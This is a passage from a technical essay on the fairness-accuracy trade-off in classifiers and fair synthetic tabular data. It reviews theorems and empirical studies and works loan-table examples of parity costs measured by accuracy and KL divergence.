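| Group a, at 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Group b, at 2.5 (most accurate) | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Group b, at 2 (equal opportunity) | 2.3% | 15.9% | 9.1% |

Equal opportunity therefore adds 2.4 points to group b's error. The lender could instead raise group a's cut-off to 2.5, but this increases group a's error from 2.3% to 3.7% and helps no qualified member of group b.

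Their first theorem generalises this. If the groups are equally separable, the most accurate classifiers already satisfy equal opportunity. If they aren't, any pair of classifiers that satisfies it is less accurate than the best for at least one group. (Strictly, the theorem compares bounds on the error rates and not the rates themselves.)

Supporters of this view tend to cite the second theorem, which states that there are always "ideal" distributions for group b under which the fair classifier is also the most accurate. In the example, one such distribution keeps the average for qualified members of group b at 4 and lowers the average for unqualified members from 1 to 0. The most accurate cut-off is then 2, the same as the fair one.

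But that correction is strange for an exam assumed to understate group b's ability, because it lowers some scores and raises none. If the exam had instead marked the group's qualified members down by one point, their true average would be 5. Group b would again be as separable as group a, but the best cut-off would be 3, which would reject 16% of the group's qualified members on the recorded scores. The theorem excludes this case because it requires the ideal classifier to be fair on the recorded data too. Nothing in the data shows that the real world meets that requirement. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal distributions aren't unique, and that reading them as true ability assumes the groups are actually equally separable.

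Under their third theorem, which does not assume an ideal world, an additional feature makes group b more separable exactly when it carries information about the outcome that the existing features lack. In the example, adding a second test on which unqualified members average 1 and qualified members average 2 raises C to 5/4. Group b's error under equal opportunity falls from 9.1% to 7.3%, and the loss from imposing fairness falls from 2.4 points to 1.6. Both improvements are measured on the recorded outcomes, so doubts about the ideal world are no reason to discount them.

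Lending may be a real case of unequal separability. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) cites evidence that credit scores are a noisier signal of default for historically underserved groups. A generator can't fix this by adding a column computed or sampled from the existing features, because the new values add no information about who will repay. Fixing it requires collecting additional features from real applicants.

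### Synthetic tables from a corrected world

If the real table is biased, a designer may want the generator to sample from a corrected distribution instead. Part of the synthetic data's distance from the real table is then the intended correction and part is the generator's error, but a single fidelity score counts both as loss. Training a model on synthetic rows and testing it on real ones has a similar flaw, because the model's score drops when its predictions differ from the labels that the designer wanted to correct.

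Dutta and colleagues suggest choosing the ideal distributions with the smallest KL divergence from the real ones, so that the corrected data remain representative. In the exam example, lowering both of group b's averages by half a point, to 0.5 and 3.5, also makes 2 the best cut-off, and the divergence is half that of the world described above. But this correction lowers scores across the whole disadvantaged group and makes its members no easier to classify. Closeness to the real data is a sensible way to choose between otherwise equally good candidates, but it is poor evidence of what the true distributions are.

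Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, base their correction on a causal model. They aim for a "fictitious and normatively desired" world in which the protected attribute has no effect on the outcome, either directly or through other features. One of their methods takes each person's rank within their own group and replaces their value with the one at the same rank in the other group. For example, a Black applicant whose debt ratio is typical for Black applicants would get a debt ratio typical for white applicants.

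They tried this on 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022, in which lenders approved 67.9% of white applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. Models trained under a stricter parity constraint predicted the real decisions slightly worse but the corrected ones slightly better. Models trained and tested on corrected data had parity gaps of about 1 point, against 19 for the real data. They ranked applicants about equally well, with an AUC of 0.71 in one case and 0.72 in the other. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.)

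The mortgage result shows only that the correction is consistent with itself. The same method removed the effect of race from both the training and test data, so fairer models were bound to match the test data better. The simulations in the paper are a stronger test because Leininger and colleagues could compare their corrected data with a fair world they had generated separately, but the methods still had the correct causal graph to work from.

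The purpose of a correction also depends on what the label records. In the mortgage data, it records the lender's decision, which may well have been discriminatory. A label that recorded repayment might be accurate and still reflect injustice, if past discrimination left people in group b with lower incomes and more of them default as a result. Synthetic data generated as if that discrimination had never happened may describe how things ought to be, but a model trained on it will misjudge some real applicants. How badly it misjudges them will vary. In simulated data with historical bias, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) finds that parity reduces accuracy only slightly when the bias affects one feature, but considerably when it affects another.

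### One table, several histories

Even a designer who wants only to correct errors has to know which errors occurred. The 1,000 rows for group b, with 400 repayers and 600 defaulters, could have arisen in at least three ways.

| What happened | Repayers among the 1,000 | Suitable correction | Effect of approving 600 of them for parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The records are right | 400 | None | 200 loans to defaulters |
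| Staff mislabelled 200 repayers | 600 | Relabel 200 rows | The right 600 can all get loans |
| 500 other repayers never entered the table | 400 | Add repayers | 200 loans to defaulters |

In the last case, the full group has 1,500 members, 900 of whom repaid, so its true base rate is 60%. Parity holds in the population, but enforcing it on the incomplete table overcorrects. Favier and colleagues prove more generally that when a table under-represents one group's positive cases, the truly fair model will normally show a parity gap on that table, and a method that closes the gap moves away from that model.

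Simulations by Wick and colleagues show the same thing. When they made positive cases from the protected group scarcer in the training data, two of the fairness methods overcompensated and became unfair to the other group. Their own method, which measured parity on unlabelled data without this selection bias, stayed close to equal selection rates. A bank could measure parity in a similar way if it has kept all its applications, including those whose outcomes it never saw.

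*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that mislabelling positive cases from the disadvantaged group harms a model's fairness far more than under-representing the group does.

The data can rule out some explanations of how they became biased. Favier and colleagues give a small example with men and women who hold different degrees. No man with only a bachelor's degree has the positive label and every man with a doctorate does, which rules out random mislabelling among men. Their true base rate must therefore be the recorded 5/7, while the women's can be at most 15/37, so equal base rates plus random mislabelling can't have produced this table. In their other example, any common base rate from one third to two thirds fits the data, and choosing one requires outside knowledge. Such tests also need exact probabilities for each combination of features, which real tables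 rarely provide.

A table with no parity gap can still be biased. In an example from Blum and Stangl, a quarter of each group is truly positive, but in group b two thirds of the negatives are missing and half of the positives are labelled negative. The two errors cancel, so a quarter of group b's remaining rows are still labelled positive. Reweighting therefore changes nothing, and a generator that aims for parity in the labels would have nothing to correct.

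### Outcomes that nobody observed

Lenders also never learn whether the people they rejected would have repaid. Suppose the bank lent to 500 of group b's 1,000 applicants and 400 of them repaid. The group's base rate could be anything from 40%, if none of the rejected applicants would have repaid, to 90%, if all of them would. Group a's base rate is 60%, so the bank can't tell which group has the higher rate. Similarly, courts never learn how defendants who were denied bail would have behaved if released.

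*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) works out what can be concluded when some outcomes are missing. Its main case measures accuracy by classification errors and fairness by the parity gap. The parity gap depends only on decisions, so it is known, but accuracy is uncertain. To test the current rule, an analyst fills in every missing outcome with whatever would make that rule right. If another rule still makes fewer errors in both groups, with no larger parity gap, it will do so whatever the missing outcomes are. The paper shows how to construct such a rule if one exists, and how much improvement it guarantees. If none exists, the data can't show that the current rule is inefficient.

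This is a rare result that doesn't depend on assumptions about the bias, although it does treat the observed outcomes as correct. It also requires some observed outcomes of both kinds for nearly every type of applicant, and a bank that always rejects certain people won't have them. The October 2026 draft doesn't yet apply the method to real data.

To determine the whole trade-off, Liu and colleagues have to assume that people with observed outcomes are no different from others with the same recorded attributes. The assumption fails if loan officers acted on something not recorded in the table, such as an impression from an interview. A generator trained on past borrowers relies on much the same assumption when it produces outcomes for applicants like those the bank turned away, and testing it on more past borrowers won't show that the assumption has failed.

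New repayment data would narrow the range, but the lender has to decide which borrowers to collect it from. For linear models, Fallah and colleagues found that when the characteristics that predict default differ markedly between groups, a lender that can't learn its applicants' characteristics from other sources should collect repayment data on similar numbers of borrowers from each group, even if one group is much smaller.

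## The view that the trade-off is small in practice, and what has been measured

The theorems allow for a loss of anything from zero to many points of accuracy. Some researchers who have tested fairness adjustments on real data think the loss is usually close to zero, in which case the dispute about biased records matters less in practice. Their best evidence comes from public programmes that can help only a small share of the people who need it. Larger comparisons of fairness methods seem to support them too, but these mostly show which methods best avoid unnecessary losses of accuracy, and the loss that remains can still be substantial.

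### Programmes that can help only a few people

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied four problems of this kind in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. San Jose, California, had about 4,500 multi-unit properties and too few inspectors to check them all every year. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to support the 10,000 students most likely to drop out in one part of the country. For the fourth problem, the researchers used public data from DonorsChoose, a site where teachers raise money for classroom needs, and imagined a service that could advise 1,000 projects at risk of missing their funding targets.

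In each case a model ranks everyone by risk and the programme helps those ranked highest. Precision, the share of those people who have the problem, measures usefulness. The fairness criterion is equal opportunity, which requires recall (the true positive rate) to be the same in every group.

Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 people who will return to jail, and a list of 500 people includes 180 of them from group a and 120 from group b. Recall is 18% in group a and 12% in group b, and precision is 300/500, or 60%. To equalise recall, Rodolfa and colleagues ranked each group separately and calculated, for each person, the group's recall if the list included everyone down to that person. They then merged the groups in order of this recall, lowest first, and took the first 500 people. If the new list still contains 300 true cases, 150 come from each group and precision remains 60%. They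 set each group's number of places using data from one period and tested the result on a later period, as a real programme would have to.

Before adjustment, recall in the jail data was 50% higher for white people than for others. In El Salvador, the disparity between students who were old for their grade and the rest reached 250%. The adjustment reduced the disparities substantially in all four settings and changed precision by no more than 1 percentage point in any of them. In an initial test on the jail data, Rodolfa and colleagues adjusted a large set of models and found that precision changed by an average of −0.06 points, with a standard deviation of about 0.9.

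None of the four changes in precision was statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that the true loss is zero. With 500 people on a list, chance can easily move precision by 2 points from one period to the next, so a loss of half a point would be hard to detect. The small size of the measured changes is better evidence.

Precision is also more sensitive than accuracy here. In El Salvador, a 1-point fall in precision would mean that 100 more places went to students who would have stayed in school, and 100 more future dropouts missed out. Those 200 extra errors among roughly 300,000 students would lower accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

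Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because many people near the cut-off had similar needs. For example, if equalising recall moved 40 of the 500 places from people with a 50% chance of returning to jail to people with a 45% chance, the programme would make two fewer correct choices on average, lowering precision by 0.4 percentage points. The loss would be larger if the features predicted the outcome much less well for one group, because the programme would have to select people further down that group's ranking.

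Rodolfa and colleagues also expect larger losses where resources are less scarce. In the jail setting, precision was nearly the same with and without the adjustment at every list length they tried. But all four programmes had short lists, whereas a bank may approve half of its applicants, so these results are a better guide to social services than to lending. They themselves present the results as counterexamples to the assumption that fairness always requires a large loss of accuracy.

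One of their side experiments suggests that building fairness in earlier may not make the final selection fairer. They trained a model under a constraint on false negative rates, then took its 500 highest-scoring people. The list was no fairer than one from an unconstrained model. The constraint applied at the model's own cut-off and was not guaranteed to hold at a different one.

### Why earlier comparisons favoured complicated methods

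The adjustment in these programmes is a form of post-processing, which leaves the model unchanged and gives each group its own cut-off. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, used about 11,000 models to test many researchers' assumption that more elaborate methods would do better. Their main experiments used five prediction tasks from a large US census survey, including income, employment and health insurance coverage, with 0.6 to 2.3 million rows each. They also ran the comparison on a survey of medical spending.

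The researchers trained 1,000 models on each dataset, pairing each of four standard model types with each of five fairness methods and trying 50 random settings per pair. The fairness criterion was equalised odds, and they measured unfairness as the largest difference between any two groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate. In the census tasks, the protected attribute was race, with four groups.

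Cruz and Hardt found two mistakes in earlier comparisons. One was that researchers had usually required post-processing to equalise error rates exactly, while allowing other methods to leave a small gap. Exact equality reduces accuracy because every group must have the same pair of error rates, and a group whose outcomes are easier to predict may reach that pair only if the system randomises some of its decisions. In one of their examples, allowing a gap of 5 points removed the need to randomise. Standard software had no efficient way to allow such a gap, so they wrote software that did.

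The other mistake was to compare methods built on models of different quality. If a fairness method uses a strong model and post-processing starts from a weak one, the fairness method may perform better only because its model is stronger.

Unprocessing is meant to correct for this. Suppose model A ignores fairness and is 82% accurate, with a 20-point gap in error rates between groups. Model B was trained to be fair and is 80% accurate, with a 5-point gap. To unprocess B, the analyst keeps its risk scores but chooses new cut-offs for each group that maximise accuracy, regardless of fairness. If B then reaches only 81%, its scores contain less useful information than A's. The analyst can now post-process A until its gap is also 5 points and compare the two models at the same level of fairness. If A is still 80.5% accurate, B's training only appeared to have an advantage because the models were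 compared at different gaps.

For each dataset, Cruz and Hardt picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, regardless of its fairness, and then varied its cut-offs for each group. The resulting curve matched or beat all the other models at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. The best model was always a form of gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. In two of the five census tasks, it was an ordinary boosted model. In the other three, it had been trained with a fairness method, which had evidently produced better scores, since the model was the most accurate once unprocessed.

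These results show that a designer with good scores and permission to use group cut-offs is unlikely to reduce the loss of accuracy further by choosing a more complicated method. They provide little information about how large that loss is. The two methods that change the data instead gave poor trade-offs on all the census tasks. One of them, which learns a new representation of each person, reached high fairness only with a large loss of accuracy.

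In 2022, Islam and colleagues concluded that post-processing was fast and coped well with errors in the training data, but gave designers less control over the balance between fairness and correctness than the other kinds of method did. Those other methods often missed their fairness targets when the data contained errors. Cruz and Hardt's software removes at least part of post-processing's disadvantage by letting the designer choose the size of the remaining gap.

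Cruz and Hardt's conclusion depends on good scores. Post-processing was proved in 2016 to be close to optimal when the original predictor is close to the best possible one, and theorists later constructed cases in which it does badly. Cruz and Hardt found no sign of such cases in their data, perhaps because boosting already predicts well on tabular data. They did not test images or text.

### Separating a poor method from a real limit

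Even the best of 1,000 models might be some way from the best that is possible. The loss that a method shows at a given level of fairness has two parts:

loss compared with the best unconstrained rule = cost of fairness + shortfall of the method

The fairness trade-off is the difference in utility between the best unconstrained rule and the best rule whose fairness gap is no larger than the method's. Avoiding it requires better features or a different fairness criterion. The shortfall is the difference in utility between that best fair rule and the rule the method found.

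Sharma and colleagues estimate the best attainable curve of error against unfairness from soft labels, which give each person's probability of the positive outcome. They use half of the labels to work out each group's cut-off for a given weight on fairness, and the other half to estimate error and unfairness. They can estimate error without recorded outcomes because the soft labels give the expected error of each decision. For example, approving someone with a 0.55 chance of repaying adds 0.45 expected errors, and declining them adds 0.55. Repeating the procedure with different weights traces the curve.

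Three of the four existing methods that Sharma and colleagues tested made more errors than this limit, some even when no fairness was required. The fourth appeared to do better than the limit in almost every test of demographic parity. They explain that this method optimises a looser bound, which no classifier is guaranteed to reach, so measuring other methods against that bound would overstate how much accuracy they lose unnecessarily.

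Wilms and Heitz (2026) used decision theory to study the same limit in *Fairness vs Performance*. They proved that, for a wide class of fairness measures, every rule on the Pareto front gives each group its own cut-off on the probability of success. This holds whether the designer changed the data, the training or the outputs. An analyst needs only the distribution of these probabilities in each group to locate the front. The proof covers one fairness measure at a time, so it does not extend to equalised odds, which constrains two error rates at once.

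They tried this on Adult with a logistic regression that did not use the protected attribute. They tested 100 cut-offs for each group, or 10,000 pairs, and compared the best pairs with an existing method that searches for good trade-offs during training. The best pairs gave higher accuracy at every level of fairness. Part of this advantage did not come from knowing people's groups, because it remained even at maximum accuracy, where the best cut-off is the same for everyone. The existing method had in effect approved some people just below its cut-off and declined some just above it.

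When that method had to reduce the parity gap to 5 points, its decisions resembled those from separate cut-offs for the two groups. It had no access to the protected attribute, but the other features contained enough information to approximate such cut-offs. This was a single example, but it suggests that a model may treat groups differently even when the protected attribute is left out.

The front can also contain rules that few people would call fair. In a simulated medical example, treatment helps patients who are ill and harms those who are healthy, and fairness means an equal average benefit for the two groups. As the permitted difference in benefit shrinks, the most useful rule for the better-off group eventually treats the patients least likely to be ill and refuses those most likely to be ill, which is an extreme form of levelling down. This can't happen when fairness is measured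 by the parity gap, because the best rules then always favour people with higher probabilities.

### Changing the balance after training

Building fairness into training usually means training a new model for each balance between fairness and accuracy. Group cut-offs avoid this because the designer can change them at any time. In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) tried to keep this flexibility while improving the scores to which the cut-offs are applied.

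When a designer relaxes exact parity, some decisions change back and accuracy recovers. Sakata and Fukuchi train a network to place borderline people close to the cut-offs for exact parity, so that even a small relaxation changes many decisions and recovers accuracy quickly. The training objective also needs a second term to keep the predictions accurate, because the accuracy regained by dropping parity equals the accuracy lost by imposing it, and a large gain is only good if accuracy at exact parity is also high.

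They score each method by its hypervolume, the area of the fairness-accuracy chart in which its results are at least as good on both aims, so higher is better. On Adult, their method scored 0.801 and ordinary post-processing 0.785, with standard deviations of about 0.04 over five runs, so the improvement could be noise. Two methods that need retraining for each balance of fairness and accuracy scored 0.724 and 0.755. These results agree with Cruz and Hardt's finding that simple cut-offs are hard to beat on census data.

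The results look different on COMPAS, where ordinary post-processing reached only 0.760, against 0.816 for the new method and 0.841 for the better of the two that need retraining. But the standard deviations for post-processing and the better retrained method were about 0.08, and that retrained method did worse than the other two on a second measure, which penalises bad results at some settings. The version of post-processing in this test also fits a separate model to each group, which may hurt its performance on such a small table. COMPAS may therefore be a case where the models' scores were too poor for cut-offs to work well, as the theory would predict.

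### Measured costs

A designer would want to know how much accuracy is lost for a given improvement in fairness, but hypervolume cannot be converted into that figure. The table gives the trade-offs that can be stated in roughly that form. The Adult figures come from Zhao and Gordon's experiment with an adversary that predicts each person's sex, and the others come from Rodolfa and colleagues.

| Dataset | Criterion and groups | Gap before | Gap after | Usefulness lost |
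|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jail outreach, Kansas | Equal opportunity: white and non-white people | Recall 50% higher for white people | Much smaller | At most 1 point of precision |
| School dropout, El Salvador | Equal opportunity: over-age and other students | Up to 250% difference in recall | Much smaller | At most 1 point of precision |
| Housing inspections, San Jose | Equal opportunity: higher- and lower-income areas | Recall differences between those two | Much smaller | At most 1 point of precision |
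| DonorsChoose projects | Equal opportunity: schools with more and less poverty | Recall differences between those two | Much smaller | At most 1 point of precision |
| Adult, moderate adversary | Demographic parity: men and women | 18.9 points | 3.2 points | 0.9 points of accuracy |
| Adult, strong adversary | Demographic parity: men and women | 18.9 points | 2.8 points | 4.4 points of accuracy |

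A loss of about 1 point is common here. The strong adversary caused a much larger loss, mainly because of how it was trained. A researcher who reported only that setting would have concluded that fairness on Adult required a large sacrifice in utility.

### Why the findings differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of fairness criterion. The public programmes used equal opportunity and the Adult experiment used demographic parity, and only demographic parity has a minimum error set by the base rates. The number of groups also matters. On the census income task, Cruz and Hardt's most accurate model had a 38-point gap in error rates across four racial groups but only a 16-point gap when they kept the two largest, so there was much less to correct.

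Base-rate gaps also vary widely across the three real datasets used in *FairPOT* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025). In a bank's marketing records, 25.6% of customers aged 25 or under took up an offer, compared with 11.4% of older customers. In COMPAS, 47.3% of men and 35.7% of women reoffended. In a set of medical records, 3.1% of male patients and 1.0% of female patients had an autism diagnosis. Exact parity therefore requires the two groups' error rates to add up to at least 14.2% in the bank data, but only 2.1% in the medical data.

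When an outcome is rare, a model can be fair and accurate but still useless, so a small bound like this doesn't mean that fairness is easy to achieve in a useful model. A model that predicted autism for nobody would have a parity gap of zero and be right about at least 96.9% of the patients in each group, but it would miss every patient who has autism.

Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by using AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks people. Their fairness measure compares how often positive cases in each group outrank negative cases in the other. To reduce the difference, they shift the highest scores in the disadvantaged group towards the distribution of scores in the other group, with the designer choosing how many to shift. They report that AUC often fell only slightly and sometimes rose. This is plausible because shifting a group's scores largely preserves the ranking within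 that group, so most of the effect on AUC comes from pairs of people in different groups.

The quality of the baseline model can make the trade-off appear larger or smaller. Some of the fairness methods in Cruz and Hardt's study were more accurate on test data than ordinary boosting, which makes it appear that fairness requires no loss of accuracy. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computing may be one reason, since one of the best methods took about ten times as long to train. A like-for-like comparison would give the ordinary model the same computing resources.

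The law often determines whether a designer may use the protected attribute when making decisions. Setting a separate cut-off for each group meets most of these criteria with the least loss of utility, but US law prohibits lenders from basing decisions on race or sex, and Fallah and colleagues note that people commonly read it as ruling out separate models for different groups. A bank may therefore be unable to use the method with the smallest losses reported in the literature. Wilms and Heitz ask whether a model that imitates group cut-offs without seeing the protected attribute should also count as discriminatory, and leave the question open.

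Random variation between data splits is large enough to explain many small differences. A test set of one fifth of COMPAS contains only about 100 women who reoffended, so the true positive rate for women has a standard error of about 5 points, as large as many of the gaps researchers are trying to close. Accuracy on the whole test set has a standard error of more than 1 point. In Cruz and Hardt's income data, a fifth is about 320,000 people, and the standard error of accuracy is below 0.1 points. Comparing two methods on the same people removes some of the noise, but a reported accuracy loss of half a point on COMPAS is still very weak evidence of a real loss.

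### Who bears the cost

An average can stay the same while many individuals gain or lose. In the example with a list of 500, equalising recall leaves precision at 60%, so the programme loses nothing, but 30 people in group a lose help they would have received and 30 in group b receive it instead. Whether this is fair to the 30 in group a depends on whether the old ranking gave them a claim to their places, which precision does not measure.

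Small groups face a further problem because a designer has less data about them. Fallah and colleagues studied a single linear model that has to serve two groups, with fairness defined as a small difference between the groups' prediction errors. A designer with unlimited data could choose the exact balance between those errors, but a model fitted to limited data misses that balance, which can raise one group's error while lowering the other's. If the designer weights the groups equally, an increase of 4 units in one group's error and a decrease of 3 in the other's raises the average by only half a unit, so a designer who tracked only the average would barely notice the shift.

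In their analysis, the gap between the fitted model's results and the intended ones shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size, so halving it takes about four times as much data. The shift tends to be larger when the relation between features and outcome differs more between the groups.

Estimates of the best attainable curve have a similar weakness. Sharma and colleagues calculated how many soft labels are enough to guarantee that the estimated cut-offs for demographic parity are close to the right ones. At high precision and a fixed weight on fairness, this number grows with the inverse fourth power of the group's share of the population. If the group makes up 10% of the population, the guarantee requires 625 times as many labels in total as if it makes up half. This is a worst-case guarantee and much less data may suffice, but the estimated limit is least certain for small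 groups, which fairness rules are often meant to protect.

Rodolfa and colleagues saw this problem in jail data in which about 11% of people were Hispanic. Choosing the best model separately for each ethnic group left larger disparities for Hispanic people than using one model for everyone. The likely reason is that the model chosen for such a small group had scored well partly by chance, which led the researchers to expect too many correct predictions from it and reserve too few places for the group. When they resampled the data so that Hispanic people were more than 20% of the population, the separate models did about as well as the single one.

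### How far the evidence reaches

Much of the recent work still relies on the same few tables. Sakata and Fukuchi used Adult and COMPAS for their tabular tests. Sharma and colleagues used Adult as their only real table, as did Wilms and Heitz. Cruz and Hardt avoided COMPAS and German Credit because of those datasets' faults, but their five main tasks all come from a single year of one American survey. The millions of rows in these tasks make the results precise, but don't make them representative of lending or medical decisions.

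The four public programmes are more varied, and three came from work with government agencies. The data from those three are confidential, so other researchers can freely repeat only the DonorsChoose analysis. All of these studies also count a prediction as correct when it matches the record. In Johnson County, the record shows who was booked into jail, which depends partly on whom the police chose to arrest. If that record is biased, equal recall means reaching an equal share of the booked people in each group, but some people with the same needs may never have been booked.

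## What parity costs a generator in fidelity to the real data

Enforcing parity leads a lender to make more wrong decisions, whereas a generator makes no decisions, so the direct effect is that its table has to depart from the real one. The minimum departure can be calculated exactly, and for the loan table it is small. But a model trained on a synthetic table that satisfies parity can still treat real applicants as unequally as before.

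### The closest table with independent labels

Suppose a designer wants a table in which repayment is independent of group, and wants it as close as possible to the real one. Let P be the real distribution of group and outcome, and let Q be any distribution in which the two are independent, so that Q(A, Y) = Q(A) · Q(Y). The KL divergence then splits into three parts:

KL(P‖Q) = I(A; Y) + KL(P_A‖Q_A) + KL(P_Y‖Q_Y)

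The first part is I(A; Y), the mutual information between group and outcome in the real table, which is the sum of P(A, Y) · log(P(A, Y) / (P(A) · P(Y))) over all combinations of A and Y. It doesn't depend on Q, so no generator can reduce it. The other two parts measure how far Q shifts the group sizes and the overall repayment rate, and both are zero if Q leaves these unchanged. The closest fair table therefore keeps both marginal distributions, and its distance from the real table is exactly I(A; Y). *Testing Against Independence and a Rényi Information Measure* (2018) defines a family of dependence measures as the smallest divergence between a joint distribution and any distribution with independent columns. Mutual information is the member of this family that uses the KL divergence.

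On the loan table, 30% of all rows are repayers in group a, 20% are defaulters in group a, and group b has the reverse. With independence, each combination would have 25%. The distance is

0.6 × ln(0.30/0.25) + 0.4 × ln(0.20/0.25) ≈ 0.020 nats

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Both groups now have a repayment rate of 50%. To get there, 100 repayers in group a must become defaulters and 100 defaulters in group b must become repayers, which is one row in ten. If someone saw a single row, equally likely to come from either table, they could guess its source correctly at most 55% of the time.

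Cutting group a's rate to 40% and leaving group b alone would also change 200 rows, but the divergence would double to 0.041 because the overall repayment rate would fall. Raising group b's rate to 60% instead would also give 0.041. The KL divergence is therefore lower when both rates move to the middle, and here it provides no basis for choosing between lowering one group's rate and raising the other's.

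When a real table has columns besides group and outcome, the closest fair table keeps their distribution unchanged within each combination of group and outcome, so they add nothing to its distance from the real data. Reweighing produces the same overall distribution.

The average can be small even when a small group changes a lot. If group b made up a tenth of the 2,000 borrowers and the repayment rates stayed at 60% and 40%, the distance would be only 0.007 nats. Both rates would move to 58%, changing 36 rows in each group, which is 2% of group a but 18% of group b.

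### One objective for fairness and fidelity

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universal Debiasing for Language Models-based Tabular Data Generation*, combine the two quantities in a single objective. Their generator Q minimises

I_Q(S; D) + β · KL(P‖Q)

Here S is the set of protected attributes, D is the set of columns that should not depend on them, such as income and education, and β is the weight on fidelity. If the mutual information between S and D is zero, every column in D is independent of every protected attribute and of every combination of them. The minimum loss of fidelity is at least as large as it would be for a single pair of columns, because the mutual information between S and D is at least as large as that between any one attribute in S and any one column in D.

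In their method, P is an existing generator trained on the real table, so staying close to P preserves that generator's mistakes. In one of their tests on Adult, P's estimated mutual information was nearly three times that of the real data.

Li and colleagues generate the protected attributes first, then the columns in D, then everything else. Only the middle step affects I_Q(S; D). Their Proposition 4.1 gives the best version of that step at each extreme. If fairness is absolute, the generator should draw D from its overall distribution P(D), whatever the person's group, which is the closest fair table again. If fairness doesn't matter, it should keep the original P(D | S). Between the extremes they mix the two:

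Q(D | S) = λ · P(D) + (1 − λ) · P(D | S)

A λ of 0 is fully faithful and a λ of 1 is fully fair. Theorem 4.2 then bounds the summed loss:

I_Q(S; D) + KL(P‖Q) ≤ I_P(S; D)

The proof relies on the convexity of the KL divergence: the divergence of a mixture is at most the weighted average of the divergences of its components. Moving a share λ of the way to the fair distribution therefore reduces fidelity by at most λ times the original mutual information, and leaves at most 1 − λ times that amount in the table. The two limits add up to the original mutual information. The printed proof treats λ as a constant, but the bound also holds if λ differs between groups, as the method allows.

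Here is how the mixture behaves on the loan table.

| λ | Repayment rates in a and b | Rows changed | Mutual information left | KL from the real table | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% and 40% | 0 | 0.02014 | 0 | 0.02014 |
| 0.25 | 57.5% and 42.5% | 50 | 0.01129 | 0.00129 | 0.01258 |
| 0.5 | 55% and 45% | 100 | 0.00501 | 0.00509 | 0.01010 |
| 0.75 | 52.5% and 47.5% | 150 | 0.00125 | 0.01138 | 0.01263 |
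| 1 | 50% and 50% | 200 | 0 | 0.02014 | 0.02014 |

When the parity gap has halved, the table's KL divergence is only a quarter of its value at full parity. The sum is about 0.0101, half of the 0.0201 that the theorem allows. The first steps towards parity add little divergence because it grows roughly with the square of the distance moved. Accuracy followed much the same pattern in the earlier example with group thresholds, where halving the gap also caused a quarter of the full loss.

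With two equal groups and an overall rate near 50%, the mutual information is roughly half the square of the parity gap, so a generator that removes 75% of the mutual information only halves the gap.

Li and colleagues call the trade-off efficient because the theorem limits the total loss. But the limit is weak, because leaving the table untouched also satisfies it. The limit also applies to the unweighted sum. If β is above 1, full parity scores worse on their objective than the untouched table.

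On the loan table, the objective is lowest at a parity gap of about 2 points when β is 0.1, 10 points when β is 1, and 18 points when β is 10. No positive β leads to exact parity, because close to parity, narrowing the gap further removes almost no mutual information but still adds to the KL divergence.

### Three targets that are easy to confuse

Researchers use "fair synthetic data" for at least three aims. The first is independent labels, where the outcome column doesn't depend on group. Everything above concerns this aim. The second is independent rows, where no column or combination of columns depends on group. The third is equal selection, where a model trained on the table approves real applicants from each group at the same rate.

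Making the whole row independent of group reduces fidelity more than making only the label independent, because the generator must also remove any link between group and the other columns. The minimum KL divergence is then the mutual information between group and the rest of the row. *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy* (2025) finds that its generator's expected loss of fidelity also depends on how strongly the other columns are tied to the protected attribute. The paper treats the measured drop as an approximation of the intended shift, not as the data's true quality.

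A credit score example shows why neither kind of independence guarantees equal selection. Suppose that 70% of group a and 30% of group b have a high score, and that in both groups 75% of people with a high score repay, compared with 25% of people with a low score. This gives the same base rates as before, 60% and 40%. A model trained on the real table approves everyone with a high score and nobody else, so its parity gap is 40 percentage points. The results below come from training the model on fair tables instead.

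| Training table | Gap in its labels | Model's gap on the table's own rows | Model's gap among real applicants | KL from the real table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 20 points | 40 points | 40 points | 0 |
| Independent labels, closest version | 0 | 31 points | 40 points | 0.020 |
| Independent labels, scores unchanged | 0 | 40 points | 40 points | 0.025 |
| Independent rows | 0 | 0 | 40 points | 0.082 |

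The model learns the same rule from all four tables. In each, most people with high scores repay and most people with low scores default, whatever their group, so the model approves those with high scores. The table with independent rows has equally many high scores in each group, so the model looks perfectly fair on it. But among real applicants, 70% of group a and 30% of group b still have high scores. Making the rows independent loses four times as much fidelity as making the labels independent, without changing any decisions.

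A fidelity score that leaves out the group column misses even this cost, because the table with independent rows then matches the real one exactly. *FairGAN* (2018) reports a similar result in its experiments, where all the synthetic datasets from its fair generators were close to the real data when the comparison ignored the protected attribute.

### Why fairness may not carry over from table to model

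*Synthetic Data* (2022) notes that a model trained on differentially private data inherits the privacy guarantee, whereas a predictor is fair only with respect to a particular distribution of features and may stop being fair when the features change. *Beyond Privacy* (2023) gives an example in which someone copies a real dataset but fills in the protected attribute at random. A user sees no link between that attribute and the other columns, trains a model and confidently deploys it. The model then discriminates indirectly because it relies on another column that depends on the attribute in the real world.

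Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction*, worked out how the gap in a model's predictions relates to the gap in its training labels. Within the training table,

gap in predictions = gap in labels + error bias

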